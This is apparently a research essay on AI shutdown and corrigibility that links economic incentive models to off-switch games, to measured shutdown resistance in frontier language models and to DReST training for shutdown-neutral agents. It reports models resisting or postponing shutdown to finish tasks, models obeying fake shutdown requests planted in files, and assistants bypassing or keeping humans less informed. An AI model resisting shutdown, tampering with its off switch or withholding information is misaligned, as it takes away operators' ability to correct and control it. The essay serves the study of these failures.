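In economists' terms, the human in this game has a private type, and the robot acts on what the human reports. Honest reporting is easy to secure because the human and the robot want the same thing. It is harder to secure from a manager who would lose a job by telling the truth.

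### Getting an agent to admit failure

Levitt and Snyder's *Is no news bad news?* (1997) opens with the film producer Samuel Goldwyn, who told his staff to say what was wrong with him and his studio even if they lost their jobs for it. Levitt and Snyder argue that bad news moves up through organizations too slowly, and that early warnings could have prevented many large trading losses, such as those that ruined Barings Bank.

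In one economic model, an agent chooses how hard to work on a project and then privately learns the project's chance of success. The agent reports that chance to the principal, who may cancel the project. The agent's pay cannot fall below a fixed minimum, so the principal has to motivate effort with rewards instead of fines.

The principal doesn't have to pay extra for early warnings if she doesn't interfere with the project. She might, for example, respond to a warning by investing in a backup technology that pays off only if the project fails. The project still runs to the end, so its result indicates how hard the agent worked. The principal can base pay on that result alone, and the agent gains nothing by lying.

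If she cancels the project, nobody finds out how it would have ended. The principal has to pay the agent something for the warning, and this payment makes a failing project less unpleasant for the agent, who then has less reason to work hard. The best contract pays most for success, least for failure and an intermediate amount for a cancelled project (Proposition 5). If failure pays nothing and the principal wants to cancel every project whose chance of success is below z, Proposition 7 gives

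pay for cancellation = z × pay for success

An agent whose project has exactly that chance of success expects the same payoff from continuing as from cancellation. Agents whose projects are less likely to succeed prefer to give the warning.

Suppose an idle agent's project is equally likely to have any chance of success from 0 to 100 percent, and a hard-working agent's project has the higher of two chances drawn this way. Hard work costs the agent 1. Success earns the principal 50 and failure loses her 50, so projects with less than a 50 percent chance of success lose money on average. The paper's formulas then give these results for an agent who works hard.

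| Projects cancelled | Pay for success | Pay for cancellation | Average return before pay | Average pay | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | None | 16.7 | 4.0 | 12.7 |
| Chance below 25% | 7.1 | 1.8 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 14.0 |
| Chance below 50% | 12 | 6 | 20.8 | 8.5 | 12.3 |

The principal gains by cancelling the worst projects. But if she cancels every project that is likely to lose money, she has to double the reward for success to keep the agent working, and she ends up worse off. Levitt and Snyder prove that both results hold generally in their model (Propositions 3 and 6). The principal should therefore promise to let some projects continue even when they are likely to lose money.

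She may be unable to keep that promise. By the time she hears that a project has a 40 percent chance, the agent has already done the work, so she does better to cancel. An agent who foresees this will work hard only under the terms in the last row, which leave her with 12.3. She would do better never to ask for warnings, which would leave her with 12.7. She could also pay a flat wage, which would give the agent no reason to hide anything, but the agent would then be idle and she would be left with 12.5.

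One solution is to let the agent decide which projects to cancel. With the pay in the second row, the agent cancels exactly those that the principal would have promised to cancel. Levitt and Snyder also find that the principal can get close to the ideal result by ignoring a few warnings at random and paying the agent a very large reward if a project whose warning was ignored succeeds. Random choice similarly solves the problem of honesty in decision markets.

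### Severance that separates good projects from bad

A chief executive who admits failure may lose the job. In *Incentives for CEOs to Make Decisions That May Cost Them Their Jobs*, Inderst and Müller (2004) consider decisions such as shutting down the firm, accepting a takeover or admitting that a strategy has failed. They find that the best pay package combines cash, stock options and severance pay.

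In a simple example, a manager receives 100 if a project succeeds and nothing if it fails. Good projects succeed 90 percent of the time and bad ones 20 percent, and only the manager knows which kind this is. Carrying on is worth 90 to the manager if the project is good and 20 if it is bad. If severance for stopping is between 20 and 90, the manager strictly prefers to stop a bad project and carry on with a good one. The board learns which kind of project it has from the manager's choice.

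The board may also want the manager to work hard beforehand. Suppose effort costs the manager 20 and raises the chance of a good project by 50 percentage points. If W is the severance payment, and only managers with bad projects take it, effort is worthwhile when

0.5 × (90 − W) ≥ 20

Severance must therefore be no more than 50. As with Myerson's manager, the two payoffs must differ by a minimum amount, which here is 20/0.5 = 40. The last row of the table shows a severance payment that, like the correction term, always equals what the manager would expect from carrying on.

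| Severance | Manager with a bad project | Manager with a good project | Gain from effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Carries on | Carries on | 15 |
| 30 | Stops | Carries on | 10 |
| 70 | Stops | Carries on | −10 |
| 95 | Stops | Stops | −20 |
| Equal to the value of carrying on | Indifferent | Indifferent | 15 |

Inderst and Müller (2009), in *CEO Replacement under Private Information*, develop this idea for a chief executive who privately learns how well he suits the firm. He leaves if severance exceeds the pay he expects from staying. A board that wants more unsuitable executives to leave has to raise severance. It must then also raise pay on the job, or the executive will shirk and collect the severance. That higher pay makes staying more attractive.

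The board can limit this effect by paying mainly for very good results, which unsuitable executives rarely achieve. In the example, if the board could find a result that good projects reach 90 percent of the time and bad ones only 5 percent, a severance payment of just over 5 would be enough. In the abstract of the published version, Inderst and Mueller (2010) therefore conclude that making it costly for bad executives to stay may work better than rewarding them for leaving. But an executive whose bonus jumps at some level of company earnings has a strong incentive to falsify the accounts. If boards want to prevent that, the best contract increases pay gradually as earnings rise above a threshold, like a stock option.

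Severance is expensive because an executive who shirks can collect it too. In the model, boards therefore keep some executives whom it would be more efficient to replace. Boards are also tempted to offer more severance later, when they care only about getting an unsuitable executive to leave. In the example, a manager who expects the board to raise its offer from 30 to 70 won't make the effort.

These conclusions depend on who knows what. When Inderst and Müller give the private information to the board instead of the executive, the board dismisses executives too often. *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) presents a model in which excessive dismissal can occur even when the executive has the information. Executives may try to get extra pay by hiding that their projects are easy, and the board can reduce that pay by committing to replace executives who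 perform poorly, even if nobody better is available.

### Why exact indifference reveals nothing

In the last row of the table, the manager gets 90 from a good project and 20 from a bad one, whether or not the project continues. This preserves the full incentive to work hard, since a good project is worth 70 more to the manager than a bad one. But it gives the manager no reason to stop a bad project or continue a good one, so an observer who sees the manager stop learns only how the manager breaks ties.

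If the manager breaks ties in the board's favor, as economists usually assume, the board gets both honesty and full effort. But even a tiny personal loss or gain can tip the manager's choice against the board. A manager who loses 0.1 by writing an honest report will stay silent about a bad project, and one who would enjoy an early vacation will stop a good project.

Economists also rely on indifference. In a footnote, Levitt and Snyder note that a flat wage leaves the agent indifferent between hiding and disclosing bad news, so the principal pays nothing extra for honesty. They suggest that this may partly explain why many firms make pay depend only weakly on results. Severance of 30 gives the manager a strict preference, because a manager with a bad project gains 10 by stopping and one with a good project gains 60 by continuing. In Inderst and Müller's model, which has a continuous range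 of types, only an executive exactly at the cutoff is indifferent. They say his choice doesn't matter, because the probability of being exactly there is zero. The correction term, by contrast, makes the agent indifferent whatever it knows.

No constant added to the correction term would solve this. If designers add 1 to the compensation, the agent prefers to stop both good and bad projects, and if they subtract 1, it prefers to continue both. For the agent to continue good projects and stop bad ones, compensation has to rise more slowly than the value of continuing. Suppose compensation is 90 percent of that value plus 5. With a good project, stopping pays 86 and continuing pays 90, so the agent prefers to continue by 4. With a bad project, stopping pays 23 and continuing pays 20, so it prefers to stop by 3.

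The same differences give the agent a reason to tamper with its shutdown button. Suppose operators might press the button during a good project. An agent that would lose 4 by stopping would give up anything less than 1.6 to reduce the chance of a press by 40 percentage points. With a fixed severance of 30, it would lose 60 by stopping and would give up anything less than 24 for the same reduction. Severance works in the economic models because the principal acts on the agent's own report. The shutdown button also has to work when operators disagree with the agent, and in that case a strict preference for continuing is dangerous.

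Designers could in principle use both methods, giving the agent 30 for stopping on its own initiative and, if operators press the button, whatever it would otherwise have received. Whether or not they press it, the agent gets 30 with a bad project and 90 with a good one. It then has a reason to admit failure and no reason to influence the operators, although it would still neglect its shutdown mechanism.

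### When the overseer doesn't know what the agent values

To set severance at 30, the board has to know roughly what success is worth to the manager. That is easy when the board pays the reward, but an AI's overseer may not know how much the AI values success. If success is worth 1,000 to the agent instead of 100, continuing a bad project is worth 200, and the agent will refuse the 30. If success is worth only 20, continuing a good project is worth 18, and the agent will accept the 30 and stop when it should continue.

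A single severance payment still works if the overseer's uncertainty is limited. The payment must be more than 20 percent of the highest value that success might have for the agent and less than 90 percent of the lowest, which is possible only if the highest value is less than 4.5 times the lowest. If the lowest is 100, for example, the highest must be below 450. If the agent must also be motivated to make the effort, the payment can be no more than 50, so the highest value must be below 250.

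The overseer might try to learn the agent's values from its choices. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out a difficulty in the opposite case, where a robot learns a human's values. If the robot sees only which of two options the human prefers, it can learn how the human ranks the options but not how much better one is than another. Similarly, an overseer could not learn from a ranking whether success is worth 100 or 1,000 to the agent. Choices between gambles would reveal more, but an agent that expects the overseer to base severance on its choices has a reason to exaggerate how much it values success.

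The correction term uses the agent's own valuation, so it requires less knowledge than severance but also gives the overseer less information. Severance carries over to AI only if designers know the agent's payoffs reasonably well. If they do, they can offer severance more easily than a board can, because they don't have to pay for it. They could also make success worth ten times as much to the agent while effort still lowers its payoff by 20. Any severance from 200 to 860 would then secure both honesty and effort.

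### When both sides know something

Researchers studying the off-switch game have mostly kept the assumption that the robot wants what the human wants, and changed what each knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational human if each has information the other lacks.

In their example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

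| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which the human still allows only on version 2.0. The human can then infer from a request that the code is modern, which they couldn't do under a rule that the assistant must always ask.

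If the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, it can always defer without loss, as in the original game. If the human knows nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't, the assistant never needs to defer (Proposition 4.3). Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can defer less when the human learns more (Proposition 4.9). In a second example, the computer may run any of three versions, and the code may be either of two types.

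| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to ask about both types of code, and the average payoff is 1. If the human can see the whole number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask only about code B. The human then blocks B only on version 1.0, where it would do the most harm, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. Seeing the whole number makes the human a better check on code B, but only if the assistant never asks about code A.

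Taking information away from the assistant can also make it defer less (Proposition 4.11). Letting the human and the assistant exchange messages first never lowers their best possible payoff. If the assistant can report everything it sees, it can always defer without lowering that payoff (Corollary 5.6). In the first example, the human would then allow only code that is compatible with the computer, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But a limited increase in what the assistant can say may make it defer less, and Garber and colleagues construct cases in which a single extra message changes it from always asking the human to almost never asking.

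Most of these results assume that the human draws the right conclusion from being asked. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what the request implies. The assistant may still defer less to this human when they are better informed. More information can even lower the payoff in this case, which could give the assistant a reason to keep the human less informed for the human's own good.

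The assistant in these examples bypasses the human even though their interests don't conflict, so rewarding it for accepting shutdown would not address the cause. The assistant and the human need a better way to share what they know. An assistant with its own goals would also raise Levitt and Snyder's problem, because it might not want to share what it knows.

### More robots, costly messages and forced choices

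*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two robots that can each ask a human for guidance. In one version, a robot defends a computer network against an attacker. Under Theorem 1, the defender asks when asking is better than taking either available action without help. If the human is fully rational and on the defender's side, any real uncertainty about which action is better is enough to make the defender ask. If the human answers at random, the defender never strictly prefers to ask.

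When both robots are uncertain whether their interests conflict, a robot sometimes, counterintuitively, becomes less willing to ask the human as the human becomes more rational. The best move for each robot may then depend on what the other does, as in rock-paper-scissors, so better advice to one also changes the other's behavior. Dable-Heath and colleagues note that a robot that asks before every action is hardly autonomous.

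Benavoli and colleagues model what the robot learns before it decides whether to ask. The human sends it a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The robot uses them to estimate the human's utility function, then carries out a new proposal, asks the human or does nothing. Their Proposition 4.1 confirms the main results of the original game. If the human makes mistakes, asking is never the best option for a robot that is certain of the human's utility. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 imperfect choices, a robot that used only its best estimate never asked, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

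If communicating lowers a robot's utility, a robot with no uncertainty won't ask even a perfectly rational human (Corollary 4.1). In the original game, such a robot gets the same utility from asking as from its best alternative, so any reduction makes asking the worse choice. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise people who value the off switch not to penalize the robot for sending messages.

They also prove that the human has no reason to lie to a robot that wants what the human wants (Proposition 4.3). They mention one exception, where a human about to make a mistake would do better if an earlier false message had led the robot to ignore the mistake. They expect honesty to be best when the human and robot interact repeatedly, but leave the proof to later work.

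Their follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, considers people who can't say which of two options is better. Developers often train language models on human choices between two answers, without letting people decline to choose. Someone forced to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently each time. A robot will interpret this as irrationality, which weakens its reason to defer to them. The paper therefore recommends letting people leave such options unranked.

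One proposal for shutdown gives the human's instruction absolute priority over any task, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. No amount of success at the task can then make up for evading an instruction to shut down. Designers therefore don't need to know whether success is worth 100 or 1,000 to the agent, as they would to set a severance payment, or any upper limit on that value, as Nayebi's weights require. But this priority applies only to instructions people give. On its own, it doesn't give an agent with other goals a reason to tell people that its project is failing and that they should order a shutdown.

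## Whether trained models have payoffs that a designer can set

Severance pay, correction terms and an absolute priority for shutdown instructions all depend on the agent having definite payoffs, and the correction term also requires designers to write those payoffs. But developers of language models reward some answers over others during training instead of writing a utility function, and they find out what a model prefers, if anything, by watching what it does.

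### Resistance that depends on the instructions

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

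Clearer instructions lowered these rates. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when the prompt added that models should comply even if this interfered with their current task. It fell to 2 percent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

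Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, because the researchers had asked the models to finish a task and gave no reason for the interruption. He adds that this was one study of one task in which resistance did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that remained after the first clarification came from one model.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated the cause in a similar setup. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied under different conditions, with 1,000 runs per condition. The team counted anything but immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter test than the original researchers used.

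| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the math | 100% |
| Same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

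The last three conditions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. In every run where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance notice, the team found references in its written reasoning to needing to complete its task or at least save its progress. They also found speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33 percent of the failures without advance notice and 89 percent of the smaller number with it.

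Google DeepMind concludes that it was unclear which of two instructions the models should follow, and that the setup provides little evidence of a drive to survive. The team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere. The original researchers' clarified prompts worked less well than the team's version when the team tried them.

### Shutdown requests in the middle of real work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more varied tasks. It takes a recording of an AI agent at work, cuts it off at some point, inserts a shutdown request and asks a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or check the digital signature, which shows whether the request came from the trusted operator.

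The tests used 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (conversations between developers and coding agents). Combining each recording with seven models, six requests and ten points of interruption gave 63,000 tests. A smaller set of tests covered the first two sources with no trusted operator and no signature check. The table shows the percentage of responses that did not comply.

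| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without | SWE-chat, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
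| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0 |

Most models nearly always stopped when they could check whether a shutdown request was genuine. Without the check, they had to guess, and they ignored some genuine requests and obeyed some fake ones. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read during a task, Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 and Grok for 15, but Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none.

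A separate AI model sorted the reasons that models gave for not complying. On Terminal-Bench, the models called the request suspicious in 39 percent of the responses that did not comply and put the task first in 22 percent. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in about half of such responses and said the work was nearly finished in 14 percent. Kimi treated a warning about its computing budget, which contained an instruction to stop at once, as a reason to finish quickly.

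On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the responses that didn't comply came after the model had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine, so doubt about who sent the request doesn't explain every case. In one SWE-bench case, Kimi confirmed the request and then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished work.

These tests measure only how models respond once a request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never making a request would count as fully compliant. They also tested only goals given to the models as instructions, not goals the models might have picked up in training. Two other models judged the transcripts and found the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench tests easy to recognize as tests. The tested models may have behaved better because they recognized them too. The judges found the SWE-chat tests harder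 to tell from real use.

### Weighing payoffs or reading instructions

An agent with fixed payoffs can also respond to the wording of a request if the wording gives it information. In one of the six requests in ShutdownMod, the agent learned that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. An agent that values useful work then has nothing to gain by continuing, and models resisted this request least on all three sources when they could check signatures. Checking a signature also lets the agent learn whether the request comes from its principal. Economists would treat both the cancellation and the signature as information, so a model's response to them is not evidence that it lacks payoffs.

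The statement that shutdown takes priority tells the model what the user wants rather than what will happen. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the models do recognize that shutdown would get in the way of their goals, but give this less weight than an explicit instruction. On this view, the instruction outweighs a motive to resist, as Myerson's wage outweighs the manager's private benefits, and the motive could prevail again where no instruction applies. DeepMind's view is that the models were only confused about which instruction took priority.

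The experiment can't distinguish between the two views, because both predict that resistance will disappear when the priority is clear or the task is already finished. The threat to wipe the model made no difference, which is evidence against a strong preference for survival, but the model could still have had a weak one.

A better test would keep the wording the same and vary how much the model would lose by shutting down. ShutdownMod comes close by interrupting tasks at different points. If models weigh the value of finishing against the effort still required, resistance should grow as the end approaches. On SWE-bench, resistance rose from 0.3 percent in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2 percent in the last. On Terminal-Bench it peaked at 4.5 percent near the middle and then fell to 1.9 percent, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed. Position in a recording is only a rough measure of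 how much work remains, but the results don't suggest a single rule for weighing unfinished work.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) asked eight models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points. In five versions of the test, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, which was shutdown, deletion, more human oversight, less computing power or reduced abilities, at a severity from 0 to 10. A sixth version instead offered free time for choosing 2. A model with definite payoffs should choose 3 until the penalty becomes too severe, and then stop choosing 3.

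Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, only five showed a clear trade-off of this kind, and none of the five involved shutdown. Mikaelson and colleagues found no trade-off in 26 combinations. The lack of a trade-off is weaker evidence against payoffs than it may seem, because a model that cares only about points and a model that is indifferent to shutdown would both choose 3 every time. The irregular responses are more informative. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all reacted to the severity of shutdown, but their responses followed neither a steady trend nor a single step.

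A model's preferences may not work as incentives even if they are consistent. Earlier researchers found that language models choose coherently between pairs of outcomes, as if they had a utility function. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes that the models had ranked highly as rewards for better work. They conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference will motivate a model in other situations. An employer in this position would know what a worker likes but could not count on a bonus to change the worker's behavior.

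Wording can also change a model's choices when it adds no information. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models the same voting problem in two logically equivalent versions. The models chose one option 4.3 percent of the time in the first version and 68.8 percent in the second. No single set of payoffs over the outcomes can explain that difference.

The incentive constraint therefore describes some of these language models' behavior, but designers can calculate little from it. The correction term has to match the payoff the agent expects from continuing to run, and a model whose choices change with the phrasing may not have a stable expected payoff. Unlike Myerson's investors, designers can change what the agent tries to do by adding a sentence to its prompt. But they can't be sure how much the sentence will change its behavior, as with Grok 4's 67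 percent.

### Training an agent to have no preference

Researchers have come closest to training indifference into a model by using Thornley's proposal for agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Thornley et al. (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, introduced Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) to train such agents and tried it on simple ones. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to more capable agents.

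The agents move around a small grid and collect coins. In one example, shutdown comes after two steps, which is long enough to reach a coin worth 2. If the agent first steps on a button that delays shutdown, it can reach a coin worth 4. The researchers score two things:

- **Neutrality** measures how evenly the agent divides its choices among the available run lengths. If p(l) is the probability of a run of length l, neutrality is −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l). With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, 0.81 for a split of 75 to 25 percent, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length.
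- **Usefulness** is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of run it chose. An agent that takes the 2 in short runs and the 4 in long ones scores a perfect 1, however often it chooses each.

During training, the agent plays the same grid many times with no memory of earlier rounds. In round i, it receives

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. k is the number of possible lengths, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

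Suppose λ is 0.9 and a run can be short or long. The best coin earns 1 in the first round either way. In the second round, it earns about 0.95 if the agent chooses the same length again and 1.05 if it switches. The agent would earn the most by alternating, but it can't remember its last choice, so the best it can do is choose at random. Thornley and his co-authors prove that any policy that maximizes the total reward is both perfectly neutral and perfectly useful.

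Dividing by m resembles compensation, because the agent gets the same reward for the 2 in a short run as for the 4 in a long one. But equal rewards alone would not make the agent neutral, since without a penalty for repetition it could always choose the long run and get just as much reward. The penalty produces the random choice, and after training the agent receives nothing for being shut down. DReST therefore makes the agent lack a preference without compensating it. Cullen and colleagues list Armstrong's correction term as a separate proposal.

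The penalty makes DReST less sensitive to errors in m. Suppose the designers underestimate m for the long run, so that its best coin earns 1.1 instead of 1. An agent that only compared the two rewards would always choose the long run. With the penalty, if λ is 0.9 and there are 32 rounds, the agent earns the most by choosing the long run about 50.5 percent of the time. DReST needs only a rough estimate of m, whereas the correction term has to be exactly right if tampering has no downside for the agent.

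### What the trained agents did

The researchers trained the grid agents with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and A2C, and compared them on new grids with agents whose reward was just the value of their coins. In a revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, they also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on written choices between short and long runs, and compared each with its original version.

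| Agent | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent (PPO) | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Grid agent (A2C) | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

The grid agents trained with DReST were also more useful on new grids, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorizing the training grids.

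A test on 500 further prompts is more relevant to tampering. Each prompt gave the language models the option of making a longer run more likely in exchange for a lower score at every possible length. This is the same choice as in Thornley's example of blocking the button. DReST training had not included any choices of this kind.

Training lowered the average probability that Qwen assigned to influencing shutdown from 62 to 30 percent, and Llama's from 42 to 23 percent. Before training, influencing shutdown was the most likely answer on more than half of the prompts for both models. Afterward, it was the most likely answer on 0.6 percent of prompts for Qwen and none for Llama. A model that always gave its most likely answer would almost never influence shutdown, but one that sampled answers according to their probabilities would still do so on about a quarter of the prompts.

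The training did more than make the models choose more randomly, which would have moved both probabilities toward 50 percent. An earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model is harder to interpret, because DReST reduced the rate at which the model influenced a human overseer from 91 to 47 percent, about what random choice would produce. In the later tests, Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it had learned something broader than the intended rule.

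### The price of neutrality

Thorstad objects that neutrality reduces performance. In the example with two coins, an agent that always delays shutdown collects 4, while a neutral agent collects 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 100, they would collect 100 and an average of 51. Both agents have a usefulness of 1, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. He points out that the loss can grow without limit, and he doubts that it is worth accepting until there is better evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

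Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness than their own measure is. But they write that an agent could score well on it only by preferring longer runs, which they want to prevent. Thornley argues that agents trained this way can still be useful in the ordinary sense, because in an uncertain world they would act as if they couldn't affect when shutdown happens. The researchers plan to test this.

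How much the loss matters depends on who should decide how long the agent runs. If operators decide, an agent that doesn't delay its own shutdown is doing what they want, and they can leave it on for as long as it is useful. The loss is real when a good result depends on the agent keeping itself running and nobody else is there to keep it running.

DReST also does not address the 2015 requirement about successors. A reply in the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that a neutral agent would build other agents if this helped it in runs of every length. Exact copies would be neutral too, and the agent would not give up anything to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice. But the training does not reward it for making sure that a new kind of agent can be shut down.
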